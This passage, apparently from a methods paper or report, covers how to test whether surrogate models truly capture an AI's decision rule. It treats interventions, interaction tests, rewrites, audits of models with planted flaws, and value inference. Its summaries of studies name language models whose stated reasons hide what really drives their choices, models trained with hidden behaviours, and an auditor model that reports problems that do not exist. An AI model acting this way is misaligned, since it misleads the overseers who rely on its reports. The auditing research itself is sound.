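| Safe, cheap | reject | approve | approve | approve | −1 |
| Effective, warning | reject | approve | reject | reject | −1 |

The joint effects are identical, but the first AI is easy to satisfy and the second has a veto. With only two attributes, the SHAP main effects would separate these cases, since the main effect is 1 for cheapness and 0 for the warning. With more attributes, those main effects can be inflated or cancelled, as described above, while the four outputs remain readable.

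A single four-cell comparison is valid only for the background it uses. For the toy AI, effectiveness and safety have a joint effect of +1 among expensive plans and −1 among cheap ones, so an auditor needs both comparisons to find the rule. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 45 pairs with 256 backgrounds each, or 11,520 comparisons. Researchers can use a surrogate to choose among them. They should rank the pairs by average absolute joint effect, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. In the toy AI, every pair would then score 1, instead of the 0 that a signed average gives.

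A surrogate's inputs can make some four-cell comparisons impossible to get right. Khodagholi and Yousefi examined a neural network that predicts how chemical changes to the two strands of a small RNA molecule affect how well it silences a gene. The network's preprocessing merged 165 combinations of changes into 90, so it had to predict identical interactions for some combinations whose measured interactions differed. This merging accounted for about 15% of the network's squared error on interactions. Most of the remaining error arose because the network predicted almost no interactions, and it did slightly worse than a model that predicted none.

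The same thing would happen to a hospital if its AI rejected any plan with a warning about side effects and ignored warnings about storage, but its surrogate recorded only whether a plan had a warning. The surrogate would have to give both warnings the same interaction with effectiveness. The hospital could find the difference by showing the AI plans that are identical except for which warning they carry.

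## Testing an attribution by changing what the AI is shown

An attribution describes the surrogate, but it also implies a prediction about the AI. If effectiveness drove a choice between two plans, making the plans equally effective should change that choice more often than making them equally affordable. Researchers can test this with an intervention, changing one attribute in the AI's input and observing whether its choice changes.

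### From an attribution to a prediction

The hospital's surrogate has weights of 1.2 for safety, 0.8 for effectiveness and 0.3 for affordability. In an earlier example, plan A was two levels more effective and one level more affordable than plan B, but one level less safe. Setting each of these differences to zero in turn gives the surrogate's prediction for each intervention.

| Version of the pair | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
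|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 67% |
| Equally effective | −0.9 | 29% |
| Equally safe | 1.9 | 87% |
| Equally affordable | 0.4 | 60% |

Equalising effectiveness, the revealed driver, should be the only change that reverses the AI's usual choice. Safety counted against A, so equalising safety should make the AI pick A more often.

When the surrogate is a boosted-tree model, researchers should get its prediction by running the altered pair through it rather than by reading a chart of Shapley values. Those values may not match the effect of changing one attribute alone.

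The AI's randomness complicates the test. If this AI behaves exactly as the surrogate predicts, two answers to the original pair will differ 44% of the time. An answer given before equalising effectiveness will differ from one given after it 57% of the time, and for safety the figure is 38%. A raw count of changed answers would therefore be misleading, because equalising safety would produce fewer changes than repeating the original question, even though it moves the probability of A by 20 percentage points.

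A sound test of a single attribute has these steps:

1. Choose cases that played no part in fitting the surrogate, and write down its predictions before querying the AI.
2. For each case, write one altered version per attribute, with that attribute equal for both options and everything else unchanged. Present every version in both option orders.
3. Put each version to the AI several times in separate conversations, including the original.
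4. Compare the change in the probability of each choice with the predicted change, for the suspected driver and for the other attributes.
5. Estimate the error by resampling whole cases, because many answers to one case reveal little about other cases.

The standard error of the predicted fall from 67% to 29% is about 15 percentage points with 20 answers per version and 6.5 with 100.

If each version gets only one answer, researchers can still use the direction of the changes. Suppose b cases change from reject to approve and c change from approve to reject. Random changes should go both ways equally often, so McNemar's test uses

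z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and treats values beyond about 2 in either direction as evidence of an effect. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied this test to seven language models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loan applications when a sentence gave the applicant a minority religion. Working backwards from the reported p-value for 2,500 applications, roughly 220 decisions changed in the applicant's favour and 130 changed the other way. A count of changed decisions alone would have made the effect look almost four times as large.

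Arcuschin and colleagues also demanded stronger evidence when they tested more attributes. An auditor who tests 40 irrelevant attributes at the usual 5% level should expect two false alarms.

### Freedman and Toni's interventions

Freedman and Toni tested their surrogates by removing an attribute from the prompt or setting it to medium for both options. For GPT-5-mini's drug choices with minimal reasoning, they made nine versions of each of 400 test prompts: the original, four with one attribute removed and four with one attribute set to medium. The surrogate ranked efficacy first, followed by safety, durability and adherence. Interventions on higher-ranked attributes changed more choices.

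They repeated the test with Qwen3-14B choosing policies and Ministral-3-14B choosing software, both with little or no reasoning. They compared each attribute's share of the fitted weights with its share of the total effect of equalising the attributes.

| Attribute | Share of weights | Share of effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, policies** | | |
| Effectiveness | 39.9% | 44.6% |
| Compliance | 22.3% | 19.2% |
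| Safety | 21.6% | 20.1% |
| Ease of implementation | 16.2% | 16.1% |
| **Ministral, software** | | |
| Reliability | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Capability | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| Maintainability | 19.5% | 18.9% |
| Ease of adoption | 13.9% | 13.4% |

The rank correlation between weights and effects was 0.80 for Qwen and 1.00 for Ministral. These correlations alone are weak evidence, because a random ordering of four attributes would match perfectly one time in 24 and score at least 0.80 one time in six. Qwen's lower score comes from compliance and safety swapping places, and their weights were almost equal. The shares are stronger evidence, because every effect is within 5 percentage points of the corresponding weight.

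Equalising an attribute often produces a pair like those in the training data, so this test is partly another test of held-out prediction. It adds the most information when it produces a kind of pair that the training data left out, such as one in which one drug is at least as good as the other on every attribute.

The number of choices the interventions changed beyond the AI's ordinary variation is harder to estimate. In the problem about protecting a hospital from cyberattacks, equalising one of six attributes changed between 9.3% and 23.8% of GPT-5-mini's choices. Two answers to the same unaltered problem differed 17.8% of the time, but that figure includes the effect of reordering the attributes and options. Repeating each original prompt exactly would give a fairer baseline for the smaller effects.

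### When the AI names a different reason

Freedman and Toni also asked each AI, as it made its choice, to name the most important attribute. Its answer matched the surrogate's driver 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software with minimal reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with more reasoning. When they asked the same AI in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was, overall agreement was almost the same, at 61.3%.

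The AI's reports were inconsistent, which limits how high this agreement could be. Two reports about the same problem named the same attribute only 62.4% of the time. By the same reasoning as for choices, a surrogate that gives one driver per problem can match at most about 79% of the reports (0.79² ≈ 0.62).

The AI's stated reason also matched the driver more often when one attribute contributed much more than any other. Freedman and Toni sorted the choices by the gap between the two largest contributions in favour of the option the AI chose. The stated reason differed from the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest. Many disagreements are therefore about which of two similar contributions was larger, but some remain when one contribution is clearly the largest in the surrogate.

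When an AI's stated reason differs from the attribute that a surrogate model identifies as the driver, changing what the AI is shown can reveal which is the better guide to its behaviour. Freedman and Toni found 314 such cases across the three settings with four attributes, and intervened on each.

| Intervention | Choices changed: surrogate's driver | Choices changed: AI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
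| Attribute removed | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute equalised | 59.6% | 30.6% |

Removing the surrogate's driver changed 73 more choices than removing the stated reason. If the cases are independent, this gap is more than four standard errors, regardless of how much the two sets of changed choices overlap. Up to four cases can be versions of one problem, but the gap would still be about two standard errors even if those versions always behaved alike. The surrogate was therefore usually the better guide in these cases. The stated reasons may still have some value. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the remaining attributes too and see whether the stated reason matters more than those do.

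Other interventions have revealed influences that models almost never mention in their stated reasons. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had language models choose the better of two responses, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. On creative writing, the swap produced a 71-percentage-point change in how often Claude 3 Haiku picked the first response, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates.

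An AI can also recognise a fact without using it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one with a better record of accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two records had no net effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and the same swap completely reversed its choices. Changing an attribute is therefore a much better test of whether an AI uses it than asking whether the AI noticed it.

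### A surrogate built from stated reasons

*LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses the AI's stated reasons as the surrogate's inputs. The researchers ask a language model to classify a text, report a probability, and list the factors behind its answer with a weight for each. They then give the model the same factors with slightly altered weights and ask for a new probability. After many rounds, they fit a linear regression that predicts the probabilities from the weights.

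LAMP changes the AI's account of its decision but not the text it was shown. Suppose an AI ignores safety but reports that safety had a weight of 0.6. If researchers tell it to use 0.4 instead, it may lower its reported probability for a safe plan because the new weight implies it. LAMP would then give safety a large coefficient, even though changing the plan's safety would have no effect on the AI's decision.

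An earlier version of *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2025) explicitly aims to test whether a model behaves consistently with its explanations, not whether the stated factors caused its decisions. It found only limited consistency. Averaged over texts, the regressions explained 16% to 42% of the variation in the reported probabilities, depending on the model and task.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the texts to shift the factors. They asked the original model for new weights and a new probability, then used the regression to predict the probability from the weights. The predictions were more accurate than both a constant guess of 50% and the regression's average. This is better evidence than altering the weights alone, because the text itself changed. But the model supplied both the weights and the probability, so the result still mainly shows that its two reports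 are consistent with each other.

### Removing, equalising and rewriting

Removing an attribute can itself convey information. If a drug profile lists efficacy and durability but no safety rating, an AI may assume that nobody has tested the drug's safety, or guess the rating from the other attributes. In Freedman and Toni's 314 cases, removing the stated reason changed 17 more choices than equalising it. The difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if the line's absence sometimes affected the AI. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests medical explanations by deleting the concepts they cite, and describes its score as a test of sensitivity, not a view of the model's mechanism.

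Equalising an attribute across the options keeps its line in the description, but the result can depend on the level chosen. Suppose an AI rejects any drug with low safety and otherwise ignores safety. If one drug has low safety and the other medium, setting both to medium means the AI no longer rejects either on safety, while setting both to low makes it reject both. Researchers can try more than one level and report each result separately.

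Changing one attribute without changing others is harder in prose than in a table of ratings. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score responses so that developers can train language models on the scores. They had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews to change one attribute, and found that it also corrected spelling mistakes without being asked. One misspelled review that began with a vowel scored −7.6. The rewritten review began with a consonant, had no misspellings, and scored −5.6. Anyone comparing only the first letters and the scores would attribute the 2-point increase to the change of letter, although the spelling had also changed.

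Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the review a second time to restore the original attribute, then comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, kept the corrected spelling and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. When they misspelled more words in the reviews that began with vowels, the estimates from two rewrites stayed near zero, while those from single rewrites became increasingly wrong.

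Rewriting twice works only if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o lengthens a plan's description whenever it makes the plan safer, and shortens it whenever it makes the plan less safe, the two rewrites still differ in length. An AI that prefers long descriptions would then seem to prefer safety. The proof also assumes that the unwanted changes and the target attribute affect the score additively.

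Other researchers try to catch the unwanted changes. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, train a separate component to capture changes common to many kinds of rewrite, but this requires access to the reward model's internal representations. Arcuschin and colleagues use a language model to discard attributes whose edits introduce other differences. They acknowledge that odd combinations still get through, such as a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. An AI might react to the oddity as well as the religion.

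An explanation can fail a rewriting test because either the explanation or the rewrite is bad. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by testing each proposed reason in two directions. If a reward model supposedly prefers a response because it gives clear steps, adding steps to the other response should raise its score, and removing them from the preferred response should lower its score. Across three reward models, GPT-4o's proposed reasons passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. Smaller models that He and colleagues trained on the results of such tests proposed reasons that passed 38% to 48% of the time.

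The correct rewrite is sometimes unclear. If researchers change an applicant's gender, they could keep the rest of the CV fixed, or also change the education and work experience that gender might have affected. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) builds test cases the second way, generating texts from an explicit model of how such attributes influence one another. It then tests whether explanation methods correctly rank the effects of different changes. Explanations based on a language model's rewrites scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, while the best method, which looks for similar existing texts, scored 0.74.

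A rewrite shouldn't be trusted just because it is fluent, but rewriting does not always fail. Toker and colleagues note that rewriting outperformed matching on an earlier benchmark, where people had edited short restaurant reviews by hand. The hospital wants to know which attributes the AI itself uses, so the appropriate comparison changes an attribute and keeps the rest of the plan fixed.

### Changing two attributes at once

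Even a clean intervention on one attribute can miss the reasons for a decision if several of them are each enough. When a plan meets all three of the toy AI's conditions, removing any one has no effect, so the intervention misses all three, as does the one-at-a-time shortcut for Shapley values. When a plan meets exactly two, removing either one reverses the decision, so each seems to account for the whole approval. In both cases, researchers need to change attributes together.

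For a pair of attributes, the researchers can run the four-cell comparison on the AI itself. Suppose that in the hospital's boosted trees, effectiveness no longer affects the prediction when a plan carries a warning. The researchers write the four versions of a plan and ask the AI about each one 100 times, in separate conversations and in random order.

| | Not effective | Effective |
|---|---|---|
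| No warning | 8% approved | 92% approved |
| Warning | 5% approved | 12% approved |

These invented results show that effectiveness raises approval by 84 percentage points without a warning and by 7 with one. The joint effect is the difference, −77 points. Its standard error is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)) / n]

where the four values of p are the approval rates and n is the number of answers per version. Here it is 5.5 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −88 to −66. The joint effect is also strongly negative in log-odds, at −3.9, so it is not just a result of approval rates being squeezed near 0% or 100%.

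Measuring smaller interactions takes many more queries. If all the approval rates are near 50%, estimating a single attribute's effect to within 10 percentage points takes about 380 answers in total, while estimating a joint effect with the same precision takes about 1,540. The confidence interval applies only to the chosen background, however many answers the researchers collect.

Testing every combination avoids having to choose a background. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses this design for freelancers' profiles and notes that it is affordable because a language model's judgements cost much less than people's. Zhang and colleagues test all eight combinations of a source's record, the quality of its evidence and the independence of the reports, and calculate the interactions from the models' choices without a surrogate.

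### Dependence in one case

A changed choice shows that the AI depended on the attribute in that case, but this dependence may not reflect the attribute's general importance. Consider an AI that always picks the plan with the higher total under the hospital's weights. Plan A is one level more effective and two levels more affordable than plan B, but one level less safe, so it leads by 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.2. Equalising affordability puts B ahead by 0.4 and reverses the choice, even though affordability has the smallest weight. If A were instead one level safer and two levels more effective, with equal affordability, it would lead by 2.8, and equalising either safety or effectiveness would not change the choice.

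To measure general importance, researchers have to average the effects over a stated set of cases, and the result can depend on which cases they include. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) makes a related criticism of most methods that alter a model's input: they measure one factor's effect on a prediction but do not recover the model's overall reasoning. Freedman and Toni's figure of 59.2% applies only to cases where the AI and the surrogate named different attributes. Such disagreements were most common when the leading contributions were close, so the same intervention could change a larger or smaller share of choices in an ordinary sample.

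## Tests in which the true decision rule was known

Interventions test whether a surrogate predicts how an AI responds to changed cases, but they can't measure the error in the surrogate's weights, because the true weights are unknown. Freedman and Toni, for example, could not look up the weight that GPT-5-mini puts on efficacy. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) notes that good predictions do not guarantee a similar decision structure.

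Researchers can test a surrogate against a known rule by choosing the rule themselves. They build or train a system to follow it, fit a surrogate to the system's outputs, and compare the surrogate's explanation with the rule. The comparison shows whether the explanation misses something the system uses or reports something it doesn't use, errors that are otherwise hard to detect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) treats such a test as a minimum requirement, on the grounds that a method is invalid if it can't detect a preference its own users have installed. Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it, because a rule simple enough to plant may be easier to recover than one an AI has learned in ordinary training.

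### Planted flaws in stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Zhiyu Liu and Xinyu Yang trained eight models on records from the International Stroke Trial. They used four methods, including logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks, to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each, giving 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

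| Planted flaw | Effect on the model | Audits that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | Log-odds fall by 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions | 24 of 24 |
| Reversal | An established risk factor lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it | 21 of 24 |
| Step | Log-odds jump by 1, up or down, above some age, blood pressure or delay | 24 of 24 |

These flaws are large, since a fall of 1 in the log-odds lowers a risk of 50% to 27%. Liu and Yang added them directly to the models' outputs, so they knew the exact size of each.

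GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could invent patients and see the model's log-odds for them, but nothing else. At the end of each audit, it had to supply a surrogate and a list of problems, both in a form a program could check. The instructions named the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention planted flaws.

The surrogates reached a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a conventional surrogate with 42 terms, so they left about 40% less of the variation unexplained. But they had a median of 128 terms, which makes them better suited to testing than to reading.

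GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 successes among 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. GPT-6 Astra could also query the model again to investigate anything suspicious, so its success rate doesn't measure how often flaws can be found from a surrogate alone.

It missed only one flaw, a reversal in a logistic regression that predicts death. Visuospatial disorder, which makes it hard to judge where things are, raised the log-odds of death by an average of 0.29 in the clean model and lowered them by the same amount in the flawed copy. The other seven reversals involved larger effects, from 0.44 to 1.75.

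Inaccurate surrogates probably did not cause the miss. The flaw changed the log-odds of 18% of patients by an average of 0.58, so a surrogate that kept the original effect would have been wrong by about 0.10 on average. But the average error across the eight logistic regressions was 0.010, so even if all the error came from one of them, its average error would be only 0.08. GPT-6 Astra's formulas must therefore have captured at least part of the reversal. It apparently failed to recognise the result as a problem, and recognising it requires knowledge of strokes as well as an accurate surrogate.

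Liu and Yang also wrote a script to find the flaws, and it found all 24. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of ten established risk factors, so to find a reversal it only had to check whether any of the ten lowered the predicted risk. GPT-6 Astra had no such list and had to devise its own search. The comparison suggests that an auditor who knows what kind of flaw to expect may not need a language model. It doesn't show how well either method would find a kind of flaw that wasn't described in advance.

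### Problems that were not in the model

GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Liu and Yang had decided in advance how to check them. To pass, a step or subgroup had to shift the model's log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a supposedly reversed risk factor had to lower the predicted risk on average. Of the 1,089 reports they could check, 655 (60%) failed.

After seeing this, Liu and Yang sorted the failures. In 412 cases the model did what the report described, but by less than 0.25. Nearly all of these were small steps in tree-based models, whose predictions change in steps. In another 79 cases the description was true of at least 5% of patients but not on average. The remaining 164 reports, or 15% of those checked, matched nothing they could find in the model.

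The 60% therefore includes many reports that were true but trivial or local, while the 15% is closer to the share of reports that were invented. The 15% is lenient, though, because Liu and Yang chose the categories after seeing the results and set no minimum size for the 412 small effects. It also varied widely between kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Reports checked | Failed the check | Not found in the model |
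|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 59% | 9% |
| Subgroup | 55 | 38% | 33% |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 81% | 55% |
| All | 1,089 | 60% | 15% |

More than half of the claims that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction had no basis in the model. Only 22 passed the check, and at least 21 of those were correct reports of planted reversals. A few more queries can easily test a claim about the direction of an effect, and these results are a strong reason to run them.

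Being listed first is weaker evidence that a problem is a planted flaw when fewer models have one. GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits in which it found one. It also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of those 21. Three quarters of the models in this study had a planted flaw. If only one in ten had one, and the audits otherwise went the same way, about 11% of the problems listed first would be planted flaws.

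### Weights taught to a language model

Researchers usually have to teach a language model a rule, because they can't add one to its output as neatly. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, or training the finished models further on new examples. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one a different kind of choice between options with five attributes. For each decision-maker, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher weighted total. The models saw 50 choices by each decision-maker but never saw the weights.

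Each model then made 50 new choices on behalf of each decision-maker, and Plunkett and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the targets were random, neither model could have matched them by relying on what people usually like. This is good evidence that a surrogate can recover a language model's priorities when the surrogate has the right form, as it did here, where both the rule and the regression add up weighted attributes.

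The correlations could be below 1 because the models did not fully learn the weights, or because 50 choices are too few to determine five weights exactly. Also, if a model always chooses the option with the higher total, its choices can show only the ratios between weights. If the attributes vary independently, we would expect a perfectly trained model to have a correlation of roughly 0.95, so most of the shortfall probably comes from the training. Fitting separate regressions to two halves of each model's choices would help test this, since any disagreement between the halves comes from the fitting.

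Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute. The answers correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. After the models were trained further on correct answers for half of the decision-makers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Unlike the stated reasons that Freedman and Toni collected, these reports concern preferences that a model could not guess from common sense.

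The untuned versions of the two models confirm this, since their answers correlated with the tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. These figures do not measure how accurately the untuned models can report their own weights, because they had never learned the preferences in question. In a fairer test of that ability, on 100 kinds of choice that the first round of training had not covered, the models' reports correlated with the weights behind their own choices at 0.46 and 0.40. Training in accurate reporting raised these correlations to 0.71 and 0.70.

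*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) considers this the best-controlled positive result on self-reports, but the result leaves open how the models produce those reports. Fine-tuning may have stored facts about each decision-maker's preferences, which a model could recite without examining how it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which matters in practice because later training could change the model's choices without updating the stored description.

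### Whether the rule took hold

A surrogate may match a planted rule poorly because the network did not fully learn the rule in training. In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained a small neural network on simulated records of patients with brain haemorrhages. They corrupted the records so that many deaths among women farmers over 65 were missing, which lowered the recorded log-odds of death in that group by 3.0. The network learned only about half of this distortion. Its predicted log-odds of death for the group were 1.6 lower than those of a network trained on accurate records.

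GPT-6 Astra found the group in all six audits in which it could run calculations, and estimated the distortion at 1.6 to 2.0. These estimates are fairly close to the network's actual distortion, though well below the planted value of 3.0.

Some planted behaviours barely appear. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours. It tests auditors, but such models could also be used to test fitted surrogates. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models, and only 7 clearly showed the intended behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did.

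Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had much better control over what their model learned. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose between investments according to the formula

log-odds of choosing A = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

where Δμ is the difference in expected return, ΔR is the difference in risk, β is the aversion to risk, and κ sets how consistent the choices are. They trained one version towards a β of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045. On new choices, their regression recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. It also accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the log-odds, which confirms that the models had learned the formula.

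Both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals implied by Buchanan and Foster's standard errors (0.000003 and 0.000017), although Buchanan and Foster state that they lie inside. The estimates are still close, with errors of 13% and about 1%. But this is nearly the easiest possible test, because the researchers trained the model on the surrogate's own formula and read its log-odds directly instead of estimating them from choices.

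*How do features act in an individual prediction?* separates the possible sources of error by running each simulated test twice. In the first run, the true formula serves as the model, so any mistake comes from the explanation method. In the second, the method explains models fitted to noisy data from that formula, and the extra mistakes show how much error the fitting adds.

### Planted interactions

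Liu and Yang also used their simulated patients to test interactions. In some sets of records, the risk of death rose only when two laboratory values were both high. They first confirmed that each network had learned at least half of the planted effect, then compared the surrogate with the network rather than with the original formula. They measured the joint effect by comparing the four combinations of high and low values.

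In six audits that used only queries, the interactions in GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were 0.97 to 1.10 times as strong as those in the networks. In six similar audits of networks trained without the planted relationships, GPT-6 Astra did not falsely report them. Queries were enough even for networks with 38,401 internal weights. These audits were easier than the task facing a hospital that sees only a language model's choices, because GPT-6 Astra could try any combination of inputs and received exact log-odds with no random variation.

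When the true rule raised risk above a threshold in one laboratory value, the networks also learned false interactions between that value and others. Three networks trained on different samples from the same records all learned one of these interactions, with joint effects of −0.55, −0.57 and −0.85. A surrogate that includes it describes the network correctly but misdescribes the rule that generated the records. Agreement among several retrained models is therefore weak evidence that an interaction exists in the world.

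Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, planted interactions in language models' answers. They had the models rate 10,000 invented Indian personas on traits such as anxiety and extraversion. They then rebuilt three models' answers so that six attributes, including gender, caste and religion, each affected the answers only separately. Finally, they shifted the answers for certain pairs of identities by known amounts.

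Many audits report an interaction when people with two identities receive answers further from the average than people with either identity alone. Two separate effects can produce this pattern just by adding together, without any interaction. Suppose a model gives women 3 extra points for anxiety and Muslims 4 extra points for depression. Muslim women are then √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the average, further than either group.

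Across 150 datasets with no planted interactions, this criterion and its usual significance test flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs. Rahul and colleagues' alternative, which fits an additive regression and measures how far each pair lies from the regression's prediction, flagged an average of 0.09. When they planted interactions, their method found 84% of them, while the older criterion found 32% even after they had repaired its significance test. They planted the interactions in recorded answers, which tests the analysis but does not show how a language model would behave after learning an interaction.

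Rounding led every method to report false interactions. Suppose a model's underlying ratings are 2.3 for a persona with neither of two identities, 2.6 with either one and 2.9 with both. The two effects add up exactly, but rounding to whole numbers changes the ratings to 2, 3, 3 and 3, which gives a joint effect of 3 − 3 − 3 + 2 = −1. When answers were rounded and no interactions were planted, Rahul and colleagues' method flagged at least one pair in 20% of datasets, and each of the published alternatives did so in at least 73%. A hospital that asks an AI to rate plans from 1 to 5 could find false interactions for the same reason.

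### Rules that an additive surrogate gets wrong

Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, simulated choosers with five different rules and fitted four kinds of surrogate to their choices. One chooser prefers options close to a middle level on every attribute. A logistic regression would give each attribute a weight near zero, because this chooser dislikes high and low levels equally. A chart of these weights would make every attribute look unimportant, although the chooser responds to all of them.

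As one would expect, the more flexible surrogates generally predicted choices better, whatever the rule. The test did not measure whether they had found the rule. The printed formula for three of the five rules is also flawed, because it multiplies the odds of choosing the left-hand option by a number meant to control consistency. At the usual setting of 10, a chooser would pick the left-hand option 91% of the time when both options were equally good. If the simulations used the formula as printed, a surrogate could predict well just by learning to favour the left.

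Neither Plunkett and colleagues nor Buchanan and Foster taught a language model a rule that an additive surrogate would get wrong. An additive surrogate with equal weights reproduces all eight of the toy AI's two-of-three decisions, so that rule would not work for this test. A better choice is a rule of approving strong drugs for severe illness and weak drugs for mild illness, and rejecting the other two combinations. No additive score can get more than three of these four decisions right, and a logistic regression fitted to equal numbers of each combination would give both attributes a weight of zero. Researchers could ask the language model about all four combinations to confirm that it had learned the rule, and then have someone who doesn't know the rule fit the surrogate.

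## From a decision policy to what the AI values

Even if a surrogate has passed every test so far, and researchers know exactly what an AI would choose in any situation, they still might not know what it values. Its choices also depend on what it believes will happen and on how well it turns its values and beliefs into decisions.

### The same refusals from different beliefs

Suppose two AIs each refuse a request when their estimated probability of harm, multiplied by the weight they give that harm, exceeds the request's benefit of 5. For the same request, the first AI estimates a 0.1 probability of harm and gives the harm a weight of 50, while the second estimates a probability of 0.5 and gives the harm a weight of 10. The expected harm is 5 for both, so both help, but they would refuse if the request were slightly riskier.

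If the AI with a weight of 10 always estimates five times the probability that the other does, the two never disagree.

| Request | Weight of 50 | Weight of 10 | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.02 × 50 = 1 | 0.10 × 10 = 1 | help |
| Borderline | 0.10 × 50 = 5 | 0.50 × 10 = 5 | help |
| High risk | 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 | 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 | refuse |

A surrogate fitted to these refusals can recover the product of probability and weight, but not the two separately. This matters to anyone who wants to change the AI's behaviour. If the true probability for the borderline request is 0.1, the AI with a weight of 10 overestimates the probability and needs better information. The AI with a weight of 50 already estimates it correctly, so better information would not change its decision.

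Researchers can try to separate an AI's estimate of the probability of harm from the weight it gives that harm by stating the probability in the prompt. Suppose the benefit of helping is 5, and the two AIs give the harm weights of 50 and 10. If both accept a stated probability of 0.2, the expected harm is 10 for the first AI, which refuses, and 2 for the second, which helps. Raising the stated probability would show that the first starts refusing above 0.1 and the second above 0.5. Harm therefore weighs ten times as much as the benefit for the first AI and twice as much for the second. Only these ratios affect the decisions, because doubling both the weight and the benefit changes none of them.

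This works only if the AI believes the stated probability. An AI with a weight of 10 might suspect that people understate risks fivefold. It would then treat a stated probability of 0.1 as 0.5 and start refusing at the same point as the AI with a weight of 50.

### Mistakes that look like values

Mistakes create a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a decision-maker by a reward function R, which scores its possible actions, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π:

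p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the decision-maker's skill, biases and errors. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

Suppose an AI always recommends the safer of two plans. Each of these descriptions fits all its choices:

| What the AI values | How it chooses |
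|---|---|
| Safety | It picks the plan it values more |
| Danger | It picks the plan it values less |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed habit of picking the safer plan |

The descriptions agree about every possible situation, so collecting more choices can't help.

The simplest description of the AI need not be the one in which it values safety. Armstrong and Mindermann compared descriptions by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces each one. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner turns "values safety and chooses well" into "values danger and chooses badly", and barely lengthens the program. The description with no values is close to the shortest possible, because it needs little more than a program for the policy, and any other description must contain enough information to generate that policy too.

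Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person's values and biases would be much longer than these degenerate descriptions, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. They present this as a conjecture, and it is less convincing for an AI with a simple goal. The natural description of a chess program, that it searches for checkmate, is probably close to the shortest one. But simplicity gives no reason to prefer that description to its double negative. The comparisons also depend on the programming language, and they acknowledge that one could contrive a language in which their result fails.

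Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we infer what others value by relying on normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. We assume that others usually pursue what they value, and we roughly agree on what counts as a mistake. In their view, these assumptions, rather than the evidence, are why few people would believe that an AI loves danger but always ends up safe by mistake. The difficult cases in practice are more ordinary. For example, an AI that recommends an expensive plan may care little about cost, or it may have compared the costs badly.

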